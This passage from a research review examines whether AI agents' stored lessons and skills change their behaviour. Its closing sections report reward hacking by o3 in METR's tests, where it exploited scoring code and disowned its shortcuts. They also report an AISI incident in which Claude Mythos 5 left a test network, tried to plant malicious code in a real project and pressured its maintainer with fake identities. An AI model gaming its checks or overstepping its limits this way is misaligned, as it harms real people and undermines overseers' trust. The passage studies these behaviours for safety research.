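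The second proposed cause is the way models process a long prompt. Zhao and colleagues divided the prompt into the instructions, the lessons, the raw records and the current attempt. They then used gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would alter the output, to estimate how strongly the model's output depended on each part. In Qwen3 models working on ALFWorld, the lessons had little influence at any stage of processing. The raw records had a moderate influence, and the current attempt dominated the later stages.

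However, they took this measurement just before the agent's final action. Suppose that, at the start, a lesson leads the coding agent to choose a single pass through the file. By the last step, that choice is part of the current attempt, so the measurement attributes its effect to the attempt instead of the lesson. The method can therefore underestimate the effect of a lesson that influenced early decisions.

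The third cause is that memory can add little on some tasks. On two sets of multi-step factual questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62 and 48 with ExpeL. It scored 63 to 65 and 43 to 47 when Zhao and colleagues altered the raw records, and almost the same when they altered the lessons. Altering even the raw records made no clear difference, so the short form of the lessons can't be the problem here. The model could apparently answer about as well from what it already knew.

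### Skills that change how an agent works

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found much stronger effects from a different kind of stored text called a skill, which is a document or program that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. They had a model write each skill from five earlier attempts and varied how many of the five had succeeded. They then tested two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as setting up and running software from a command line.

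| Agent and test | No skill | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

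Skills from successes beat having no skill in all six comparisons, and skills from failures did worse in all six. Both kinds were documents in the same format, so their contents must have affected what the agent did. The test tasks matched the tasks the skills came from, so a skill from five successes could describe a solution to much the same problem.

The format mattered too. When Codex got cleaned-up records of the same five successes instead of a skill, it completed only 44.5 per cent of the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, fewer than with no help. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low score to the failed branches and irrelevant exploration that such records preserve. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that records helped more than lessons.

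To see why skills helped, the study compared runs with and without them and classified a sample of 240. It attributed the effect to "procedural anchoring" in 65.7 per cent of the skill cases, meaning that the skill kept the agent to a reliable sequence of setup steps, tools and checks. In only 4.5 per cent did the skill supply a fact the agent lacked. These figures rest on a reading of the records, and an agent may follow a good sequence for reasons other than the skill. Still, they suggest how a lesson could matter without containing anything new. The coding agent surely knows that reading a file once per customer is slow. A skill that has it estimate the running time before writing any code makes it use that knowledge.

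Agents also had trouble finding the right skill. Jiang and colleagues put the skill for each task in a pool with others and recorded which ones the agent used. The right skill made up 29.6 per cent of those used when the pool held five skills and 3.3 per cent when it held 100, compared with 20 and 1 per cent for random choice. Yet the agents' success rate stayed stable, partly because related skills could also help. An experimenter who swapped a skill for a related one might therefore see no change in the score and wrongly conclude that the agent ignored skills altogether.

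An agent's own procedures may matter most on long tasks where each step depends on the last. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Minecraft agent with files for facts, plans and reusable procedures. Each entry cites the recorded episodes behind it, so the agent can check a doubtful lesson against the original images. With GPT-6 Astra, the agent reached 16 of 24 milestones on the way to defeating the Ender Dragon, compared with 12.7 for the best alternative. On a test with circuit-design software, it scored 0.440, compared with 0.267 for an agent without lasting memory.

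A procedure that reliably gets an agent past one milestone could let it reach others it would never have reached otherwise. But these scores compare whole memory systems, and the files also hold maps, images and plans, any of which could account for part of the gain.

### Many notes and few notes

*The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026) starts from the problem that an agent has to decide what to save before it knows what it will need. Anthropic tested how its Claude models handle this in the game *Pokémon Red*. According to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*), Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote down every battle, item and character it met. After 10,000 steps it had 413 files, many of them out of date, and had won one of the game's badges. Claude Fable 5 saved only strategies, plans and rules it had tested, in nine files (ten in Lorica's account), and won four badges.

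This comparison can't show that fewer notes are better, because the newer model would probably play better with any memory. A fairer test would give each model the other's files. If Sonnet 3.7 got further with Fable 5's notes than with its own, the notes would explain part of Fable 5's better play.

A single mistaken note is more informative about whether stored lessons cause behaviour. An agent playing a game had recorded the wrong location for a building and kept falling into the same trap on the way there. Anthropic then ran a process it calls dreaming, in which the model rereads its logs between sessions and revises its memory. The model corrected the note, and the agent got past that part of the game. This is only one case, and dreaming may have altered other notes as well.

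The instructions given to a model can matter as much as its stored notes. Lorica writes that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one of Anthropic's experiments. He adds that older models sometimes had to be told to read their notes, test their assumptions and save what they had verified.

The harm done by out-of-date notes is also evidence that agents use what they store. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added to its memory then scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) likewise reports that stale memory made an agent worse at later tasks. If agents ignored the content of their notes, it shouldn't matter so much whether the notes were still true.

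### Notes about puzzles that return

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a benchmark that makes it easier to see where a lesson gets lost. Each puzzle has a hidden rule for turning one grid into another. The agent sees 25 puzzles eight times each, always with a new grid, so it can reuse the rule but not an old answer. Each example it requests and each wrong answer adds one unit to its penalty, up to eight of each. A puzzle it fails to solve receives the full penalty of 16 units.

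The control is the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle. If U₀ is the wiped agent's average cost and U is the cost with memory, the share saved is:

`S = (U₀ − U) / U₀`

An agent that spends 3 units per puzzle where its wiped twin spends 4 has S = 0.25. After the 200 rounds, Lenton and colleagues froze each agent's memory and tested it on new grids for the same 25 puzzles:

| What the agent carried over | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
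|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Its own notes, with instructions to save and reuse a tested program for each puzzle | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| The examples it had paid for, which a simple program replayed | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Tested programs, which the scaffold saved and ran automatically | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With both models, replaying the old examples saved more than the agent's own notes did. This resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding about raw records and lessons, but the reasons are easier to trace here. GLM, the agent in Lorica's example, had a rule for every puzzle but was seldom shown the right one, because the scaffold displayed only six entries at a time and selected them without information about which puzzle was coming.

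Three scaffolds failed in different ways with another model, GPT-6 Luna. One kept notes for later sessions only if the agent marked them as global, and the agent never did. Another never moved anything into its long-term memory. The third, hermes-agent, loaded its stored skills every time a puzzle returned, but they contained only general advice and did not change what the agent spent. With instructions to save and reuse a program for each puzzle, all three cut spending by between 62 and 72 per cent.

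Lenton and colleagues also had GLM write the notes for the weaker Qwen model. GLM left about a hundred notes and files, but Qwen saved almost nothing with them (0.06). Telling GLM to write and check programs didn't help either (0.01). Qwen saved 34 per cent only when it also had instructions to use the programs. The same instructions had made almost no difference when Qwen wrote its own notes, so the saving depended on both good notes and an explicit procedure for using them.

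The choice of measure matters here as well. GLM solved nearly every puzzle, so its success rate had little room to improve, but the notes reduced how much of its budget it used. Once GLM had encountered every puzzle, it used 13.6 per cent of the budget on each one it solved, compared with 17.5 per cent for the wiped agent.

### Retrieval, specificity and prior knowledge

Infrequent retrieval explains much of GLM's difficulty. If the coding agent retrieves its lesson about running time nine times out of ten, it writes the fast function 75 per cent of the time, as worked out earlier. If it retrieves the lesson only 26 per cent of the time, as GLM did with its rules, it writes the fast function 43 per cent of the time (0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.3 = 0.43). The lesson is as effective as before when the agent retrieves it, but it now raises the average rate by only 13 percentage points instead of 45.

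Retrieval may explain part of Zhao and colleagues' results with ReasoningBank, which always supplies its three closest lessons, even if none of them fits the task. Replacing an unsuitable lesson with symbols removes nothing useful. Researchers could check this explanation by having people judge which lessons fit, then analysing the tasks with suitable lessons separately. Retrieval can't explain the results with ExpeL, because ExpeL puts its lessons into the prompt for each new task.

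Specificity explains more of the evidence. Advice to look up an exact name and the general skills in hermes-agent had little effect, while the location of a building and a program for one puzzle had clear effects. But the agent can also run a program, which it can't do with advice, and a raw record shows the form and order of the actions as well as their content. To test specificity alone, an experimenter could write two lessons of equal length about the slow function. One would recommend handling large files efficiently, and the other would recommend going through the file once with a running total for each customer.

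Even a specific memory doesn't help a model that doesn't need it. The raw records for factual questions were quite specific, and altering them changed little. But Jiang and colleagues' skills helped even though they rarely supplied a missing fact. It seems to matter less whether the model knows something than whether it would act on it without a reminder. If the coding agent already wrote the fast function 95 per cent of the time, even a perfect lesson could add only five percentage points.

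These results suggest that a lesson changes behaviour when it reaches the model and recommends a step that the model can carry out but would often have missed. None of these experiments varied all three conditions separately, so this is still a hypothesis. Qwen's trouble with GLM's programs suggests that a weak model may also need instructions on how to use what it reads.

### What insensitivity to a lesson proves

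If an agent succeeds equally often with a real lesson and with symbols, its average success on those tasks didn't depend on the lesson's content. This undermines a claim that the agent improved by learning from its past attempts. In the ReasoningBank experiment, the presence of the text, rather than its content, best explains most of the gain.

The agent may still have behaved differently in the two conditions. Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of behaviour, but their main comparisons use success rates. An agent might reach the same result by a longer route, as the pendulum critic in *REFLEX* did when given shuffled evidence. Comparing the agents' actions and costs, as well as their scores, would reveal such a difference.

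A lesson can influence individual tasks even if it has no overall effect, because its benefits on some tasks can cancel out its harms on others. This may have happened with reflection in the Battleship games.

Deleting a useful lesson may also change nothing if something else in memory can replace it. Suppose the coding agent's memory holds both the advice to go through the file once and a record of a program that does so. Deleting only the advice may change nothing because the agent can copy the record, but deleting both might bring back the slow function. The experimenter therefore has to remove the two separately and together before concluding that either had no effect.

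Reversing a lesson's advice is a stronger test than scrambling it, but a capable model may reject bad advice while following good advice. If a lesson tells the coding agent to read the whole file once per customer, and the agent reads it only once, it may have rejected the advice as inefficient. The clearest test uses a lesson containing information the model could not already have, such as which of two identical-looking databases holds the current orders. The experimenter can swap the database names in the lesson and see which database the agent opens first.

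## Whether lessons carry over to new tasks

A lesson can change what an agent does and still make it worse at its next task. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from an agent that writes programs in R to analyse clinical and biological data. The agent read a skill before every task, and a method called SkillOpt revised the skill after each round of practice. One revision added general checks, such as whether all required files exist and whether tables have the expected numbers of rows and columns. A later revision changed an instruction to create a summary file when required into one to always create it.

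On the practice tasks, the general checks raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points and the rule about summary files raised it by 5. On new tasks, the checks raised it by 10 points, but the rule lowered it by 5. Each set had 40 tasks, so these are differences of one to four tasks, and chance may have affected their size. The rule's wording is still clearly faulty, because it treats something true of only some tasks as true of all of them.

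### How much of a gain survives

Piao and colleagues compared six ways of producing a skill on six sets of tasks, which included editing spreadsheets, fixing software bugs and answering clinicians' health questions. In one method, the model wrote the skill only once. In the other five, including SkillOpt, it revised the skill over up to 20 rounds of practice. Every method used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The test tasks were new examples of the same kind of work, such as different spreadsheets, and were kept hidden until each skill was final.

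To measure what carried over, they calculated how far each skill raised the agent's score above its score with no skill, on the practice tasks and on the test tasks:

`retention = gain on test tasks − gain on practice tasks`

On spreadsheets, a method called EvoSkill raised the practice score by 17.5 points, from 42.5 to 60.0 per cent, but the test score by only 2.5, from 27.5 to 30.0 per cent. Its retention, the test gain minus the practice gain, was therefore −15.0 points, the lowest in the study. The test spreadsheets were harder, since the agent with no skill scored 15 points lower on them than on the practice ones. Comparing gains instead of scores accounts for this.

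Each of the 36 combinations of method and task set produced a skill, and 21 of these skills improved the agent's performance on the practice tasks. On the test tasks, five of the 21 kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. With ten of the 36 skills, the agent scored lower on the test tasks than it did with no skill.

Even sound skills are likely to do somewhat worse on new tasks. A skill that does well on 40 practice tasks has probably had some luck that won't repeat. The test sets were also small, with 17 to 40 tasks each. But the text of the skills suggests that luck was not the only cause. One skill specified column names and an output file name as if every spreadsheet had them, and another imposed a checklist without saying when it applied. Piao and colleagues give these as examples and did not measure how common such faults were.

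Reading a skill can reveal some of these faults. When another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the finished skills from their text alone, its ranking agreed with the test results in 108 of 126 pairs. It was much worse at predicting the effect of a single revision. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the actual change for spreadsheets and about zero for the R tasks, and it rated both the general checks and the rule about summary files as harmful. An agent that approves its own revisions by rereading them probably has the same difficulty.

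### Learning how to write a skill

Piao and colleagues think the trouble comes from using one document both to record what the agent has learned and to instruct it on every future task. Their remedy, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), keeps only a guide to writing skills. The guide's six parts cover reading the task, choosing tools, writing a procedure, checking the result, diagnosing a failure and repairing it. For each new task, the model reads the guide and the task's files, writes a skill for that task, and discards the skill afterwards.

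For the coding agent, a lasting skill might be an instruction to group the rows by customer number, which would be wrong for the warehouse totals. A guide would include instructions to find out which column identifies each group and how many rows the file has. The skill for the warehouse task would then name the right column.

When a practice task fails, the model looks for the first step that went wrong and rewrites the part of the guide that should have prevented it. The scaffold then tests the old and new guides on the same validation tasks. It keeps the new guide only if it fixes more than twice as many tasks as it breaks, so a revision that breaks two tasks must fix at least five.

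GSO had the highest test score on all six sets of tasks:

| Tasks | No skill | Best other method | GSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 27.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Clinical data in R | 58.8 | 64.7 | 76.5 |
| Biological data in R | 43.5 | 43.5 | 60.9 |
| Software bugs | 17.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 |
| Health questions | 23.9 | 32.4 | 36.7 |
| Scientific images | 58.3 | 61.4 | 70.0 |

GSO has an advantage in this comparison because, at test time, it gets an extra model call to write each skill, checks its output and may try once more. The other methods get none of this help. The first version of the guide, which people wrote, also already told the agent to check its results and attempt one repair. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their results support the method as a whole but do not show which part is responsible. Running the first version of the guide on the test tasks with the same extra help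 would show how much the agent had learned from practice.

One result suggests that GSO avoids fitting its practice tasks too closely. On spreadsheets it scored 55.0 per cent in practice, below SkillOpt's 67.5, but it did much better on the test tasks.

### What a model removes from an expert's skill

Models also rewrite skills without any practice results, for example to shorten them or adapt them to another agent. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects skills written by experts. They gave six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, an expert's skill, a one-sentence description of its topic, and an instruction to find problems and improve the text. Each model then kept rewriting its own version for 30 rounds without seeing a task or a result.

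The main test was SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and office work. Each model attempted the tasks with the skills it had rewritten. The average success rate fell by 7.1 points after one round of rewriting, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after 30. MiMo-V2.5-Pro improved slightly after its first rewrite, but by the last round all six models did worse than with the expert's text. On a set of medical calculations, the models ended up doing worse with the rewritten skills than with none. Average accuracy was 89.7 per cent with the original skills, 78.7 with the rewritten ones and 81.1 with none.

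The model can draw only on the existing text and its own knowledge, as in self-critique without outside evidence. Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from the topic alone, to find out what it would have written without the experts' text. They then divided the experts' skills into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code, and used a language model to judge which items appeared in the ten skills and which remained after the rewriting.

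Across SkillsBench and two sets of questions, 84.2 per cent of the items that appeared in all ten skills survived all 30 rounds, compared with only 23.1 per cent of the items that appeared in none. For example, an expert's skill for the coding agent might say to test every function, and also that orders from before 2023 use an older customer number. The model is likely to keep only the first instruction, which it would have written without help.

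This pattern alone doesn't prove that the missing items caused the decline, so Guo and colleagues put them back. They started with the skills from the last round and removed any weakened or altered versions of lost items, which would have contradicted the originals. They then restored the experts' wording in three different ways:

| Skill | Average success on SkillsBench |
|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% |
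| After 30 rewrites | 25.7% |
| With lost items that the model sometimes writes itself | 30.1% |
| With lost items that the model never wrote itself | 34.5% |
| With all lost items | 35.8% |

Restoring the items that the model never wrote itself recovered 8.8 points, twice as much as restoring the other lost items. Restoring everything added little more, so the amount of text can't explain the recovery. Guo and colleagues also tested deleting about a quarter of the words from the original skills. Deleting items the models never wrote themselves lowered the success rate of two GPT models by an average of 4.6 points, while deleting the same amount of other material raised it by 0.6 points.

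This may be compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that skills seldom supplied a fact the agent lacked, because a model writing a skill may leave out a step even when the step relies on knowledge the model already has. The skills also differed, since a model wrote Jiang and colleagues' skills from earlier attempts and experts wrote these.

How much a skill helps depends a good deal on where it came from. According to Guo and colleagues, the original SkillsBench study found that expert skills raised the average success rate of 18 agent configurations by 16.6 points, while agents that wrote their own skills did worse than agents with none. But Jiang and colleagues' model-written skills helped on SkillsBench when they came from successful attempts, probably because they drew on outside evidence about what had worked.

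Guo and colleagues also tested SkillDiff, a method that leaves the expert's text unchanged but tags each item that the model never wrote itself and adds a note asking the agent to carry those items into its plan. It raised success on SkillsBench by 4.8 points on average, and all six models improved. But some gains were small, including one of a single task. GPT-5.6 Luna's score with an unchanged skill had a standard deviation of 3.9 points from run to run, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Tagging the same number of items at random would show whether it matters which ones the agent attends to.

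### Luck and the order of tasks

An agent that saves lessons as it works can also learn different things from the same tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which saves step-by-step procedures from successful attempts. The agents used GPT-5-mini to carry out tasks on websites. This version of ReasoningBank received the true result of each attempt, whereas the original relied on a model's judgement of whether the attempt had succeeded.

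Each experiment was run three times. On WebArena's tasks for GitLab, a website for software projects, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. The standard deviation across runs grew in 17 of 24 comparisons and shrank in five. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, but there is good reason to expect an increase, because early luck affects what the agent saves, which affects every later task.

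ReasoningBank's average gain on WebArena was only 1.5 points, from 54.8 to 56.3 per cent. If the memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Ye and colleagues' newer agent already did slightly better without memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro had done with ReasoningBank on the same tasks, so it may have had less to gain from the lessons.

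Even the small gain depended on the order of the tasks. The standard order begins with easy tasks. The agent without memory succeeded on about 75 per cent of these, but its success rate later fell below 40 per cent. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the score by an average of 4.5 points. In one shuffled order, the agent scored 49.8 per cent with ReasoningBank, 49.1 per cent with Agent Workflow Memory and 54.8 per cent without either.

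To find out why, they read the agent's notes. In many, the agent recommended using a website's programming interface, though it could only use a browser. In others, it advised asking the user for confirmation, though no user was there to reply, and following this advice could leave it waiting until its time ran out. In another case, a user of an online shop asked for something to relieve teeth grinding. The task was to find a mouth guard, but the agent told the user to see a dentist. It concluded from the failure that it should gather more details about the patient before giving medical guidance.

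One mistaken method spread to later tasks because it sometimes worked. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough for the evaluator to accept, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier in a run it saved the lesson, the more often it retrieved it afterwards. This resembles Levitt and March's superstitious learning, because a chance success reinforced a method that was generally wrong.

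Better information helped the agent write better lessons. Ye and colleagues gave the lesson-writing part of the system the marking criteria, any error messages from the website and a description of what the agent could and couldn't do. ReasoningBank's score in the same shuffled order rose from 49.8 to 52.7 per cent, still below that of the agent without memory.

Task order can change which method appears to be best. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), SkillOpt performed best when an agent learned from five tasks in their original order, SkillBoost when the order was reversed, and a third method in another order. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) reports a more stable system, which tracks each skill's successes and failures. Changing the order lowered its accuracy on 80 tasks only from 85.0 to 83.8 per cent, a difference of one task. But it scored 100 per cent in both orders on two of its three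 sets of tasks, so these may have been too easy to show an effect of order.

An average gain can also come from a small part of the tasks. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), one method scored 3.46 points higher when it could keep learning than when its memory was frozen. With one group of tasks excluded, it scored 1.68 points lower when it could keep learning.

### Testing a lesson before keeping it

These results suggest that an agent should treat a new lesson as a guess. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), a procedure for testing such guesses. In a preliminary study, they found that lessons in ordinary prose often helped with similar tasks. However, these lessons, especially the broadest ones, did harm on tasks that looked similar but required something else.

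FGSE therefore requires each lesson to specify when it applies, what the agent should do, what result to expect, and which evaluator will check it. One example lesson applies when a user asks for a return flight and gives the origin, destination and both dates. The agent should select a return trip and fill in both dates before it searches. The expected result is a search with both dates in it, and the booking database provides the check.

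The scaffold then adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's results with and without it on three kinds of test case. The last column applies the method to the coding agent's lesson about running time:

| Purpose | Cases | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 8 | Average score rises by at least 3 points | Total another large file by warehouse |
| Overreach | 16 | No more than 5% get worse or miss the expected result | Total a file of 20 rows |
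| Regression | 16 | Average loss is no more than 1 point | Repeat functions that already passed |

The agent keeps the lesson only if it meets all three requirements. If the lesson helps but applies too widely, the scaffold can narrow its conditions once and test it again. For example, one lesson was to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request contained the word "reschedule". It raised the score on transfer cases by 10.4 points but failed three of the 16 overreach cases, which included requests to create a second event. The narrower version applied only when there was exactly one matching event and the user wanted to change its time. It raised the score by 7.6 points and failed no overreach cases.

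Testing also screens out lessons that the agent ignores, because an ignored lesson should produce no gain. Zhao and colleagues found that agents often ignore lessons. But testing would not expose a lesson that works only as a placebo.

In one run, FGSE kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on the transfer cases, usually because they did too much damage elsewhere. A system that checked only for improvement would have kept those 101 too.

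With DeepSeek-V3.1, FGSE completed 78.8 per cent of tasks on AppWorld, compared with 68.2 for ACE with the same model. Of the lessons it kept, 3.6 per cent later lowered performance on other tasks, against 7.9 per cent for ACE. Many of the other systems in the comparison used different models, so their scores are harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of FGSE:

| Version | AppWorld score | Overreach failures | Harmful lessons kept |
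|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 78.8% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| No overreach cases | 75.8% | 18.6% | 10.6% |
| No regression cases | 76.9% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| Lessons in ordinary prose | 72.9% | 16.7% | 11.3% |
| A language model as evaluator | 74.1% | 13.8% | 9.4% |

The last row shows how much the method depends on a reliable evaluator. When a language model's verdicts replaced database checks and other automatic tests, FGSE kept more than twice as many harmful lessons. Reliable automatic checks exist for bookings and software tests, but not for much of what people ask agents to do, such as writing a persuasive letter. The scaffold also needs a safe place to run the tests, since it can't book real flights to check a lesson.

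Even with a perfect evaluator, the tests can pass a lesson that overreaches too often. One failure among 16 overreach cases is a rate of 6.25 per cent, which is too high, so a lesson has to pass all 16. But a lesson that fails one such case in ten still has a 19 per cent chance of passing them all (0.9 to the power of 16). Being 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 cases without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove that a stricter version of their rule controls this risk, but only for tasks like the test cases, and their main experiments use the simpler rule. The testing load is already heavy, because each lesson needs 40 cases and one attempt at a task can produce three lessons.

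It is also unclear how much FGSE would help a stronger agent. FGSE's best score on WebArena was 39.8 per cent, while Ye and colleagues' agent, which used a different model and scaffold, scored 54.8 per cent without memory. A strong agent makes fewer mistakes it can learn from, and a bad lesson could disrupt more of what it already does well.

### Whether tested lessons amount to double-loop learning

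Testing their explanations openly would have been double-loop learning for Argyris's consultants, because they would have had to give up values such as winning and staying in control. An agent with FGSE also tests its explanations, but developers built those tests into its scaffold. The agent gave up nothing to run them, and its goal hasn't changed.

FGSE is therefore a better form of single-loop learning under the 1996 definition. A lesson's conditions are assumptions about when a strategy will work, so narrowing those conditions changes the assumptions. GSO improves the way an agent produces strategies. In both methods, the standard of success comes from an evaluator that the agent doesn't question. In FGSE, developers also choose how much improvement to require and how much damage to allow.

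FGSE would tend to prevent double-loop learning, because it protects the existing standard whether or not that standard is good. Suppose the coding agent finds out that its totals go into a nightly report that nobody is waiting for, and proposes a lesson to ignore the two-second limit on such reports. If the tests still enforce the limit, slower functions will fail and the scaffold will reject the lesson, even though the developer might have agreed with it. The scaffold would also reject a lesson that the developer would probably not want, such as returning estimates when exact totals are slow.

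Standards have no such protection when models rewrite without tests. Guo and colleagues repeated their experiment with the customer service policies of an airline and a shop, which state the rules an agent has to follow. After 30 rounds of rewriting, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate fell from 72.6 to 18.9 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 64.0 to 25.6. Some of the lost or altered text probably set out what the company allowed, so the rewriting may have changed the agents' standards as well as their methods. This would not be double-loop learning either, because the models were not correcting an error in those standards and had no evidence that anything was wrong.

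In FGSE, the standard for success can change only through the evaluator listed in each lesson, which Tang and colleagues set to the benchmark's own checks. If an agent could choose the evaluator, it could propose returning estimates and pick a test that measures only speed. The lesson would pass, and the agent would have changed what counts as success without anyone asking whether exact totals still mattered.

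## Whether self-critique reaches an agent's goals, and whether it should

If the coding agent picks a test that measures only speed, anyone who reads the test can see that exactness no longer counts. The change is harder to see if the agent still names the right standard when asked. In June 2025, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, described such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It uses "reward hacking" to mean getting a high score by exploiting a task's setup or scoring instead of doing the task.

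### Models that disown their own shortcuts

In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program, and the scoring system compared the program's result with a correct answer. The model wrote a program that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already worked out. When METR asked whether this plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted. A clearer explanation of the task might prevent these shortcuts. In the first case, a critique pointing out the problem would have given o3 no new information.

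METR also tried four additions to the prompt of another task, running each one 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although it may have recognized the scenario as artificial.

METR found the behaviour in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The model could see the whole scoring program in the RE-Bench tasks, which may have suggested the shortcut and made it easier. Those tasks may also be harder, and METR used a different scaffold for them.

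METR asked about the user's intention, which a model can report correctly without giving it much weight. Similarly, the coding agent could agree that the developer wants the two-second limit enforced and still raise the limit. But METR notes that models also claim they would never cheat. That is a claim about their own conduct, so here the espoused theory and the theory-in-use clearly differ.

METR suggests that the difference comes from training. Cheating can earn a high score in reinforcement learning, and METR's tasks probably look more like the exercises that teach models to score well than like those that teach them to follow people's wishes. If so, the model has learned to describe one standard when asked and to act on another when working on tasks. Reflection would then have to make the model apply the standard it describes to its work on tasks, and answering a question correctly doesn't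 do that by itself.

### A model that called an attack harmful and continued it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more serious case in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went outside the network and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

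The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the conditions differed from ordinary use. Even so, most runs stayed within the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 acted outside the test in ways that affected real people or organizations.

The Institute wanted to know whether the model had simply mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarizes its answer, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the experiments in full. The experiments made use of the way agents handle long tasks. An agent can't keep everything in its context, so the scaffold periodically replaces the full record with a summary, and the agent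 continues from there.

The original summary used words such as "persona" for real people. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral wording and then made as many as 16 further edits, each adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. From each version, they let the model continue the task in a simulation with no internet access, and separately asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

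With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test, but its conduct did not change. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation for an attack as continuing. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

The agents in the earlier placebo experiments may never have used their lessons. Mythos 5 evidently did use the edited summary, because its answers changed when the summary did. The added facts changed how it described the situation but not what it did, while a direct order changed what it did in most runs. This suggests that lessons written for an agent should state what it must not do, as well as the facts from which it could work that out.

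Five other models also attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Because the size of the gap depended on the question, a single question is a poor measure of an agent's espoused theory.

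The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they came to continue. In that reasoning, they considered real-world harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model. In the rest, the model never raised the question of harm, although it could answer that question correctly when someone else asked.

When the models did argue that the maintainer was simulated, they often argued badly. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument. In 90 per cent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17 per cent, it argued that the maintainer had to be part of the test because a proper test would never allow an attack on a stranger, but this assumes that the attack was part of the test, which is the point in dispute.

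None of the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general weakness in reasoning doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it. In a review of separate incidents, Anthropic also found that its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

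Argyris thought embarrassment and threat made his consultants hold on to accusations they had no evidence for. If the Institute's explanation is right, pressure to complete a task can produce the same behaviour in a system with no reputation to protect.

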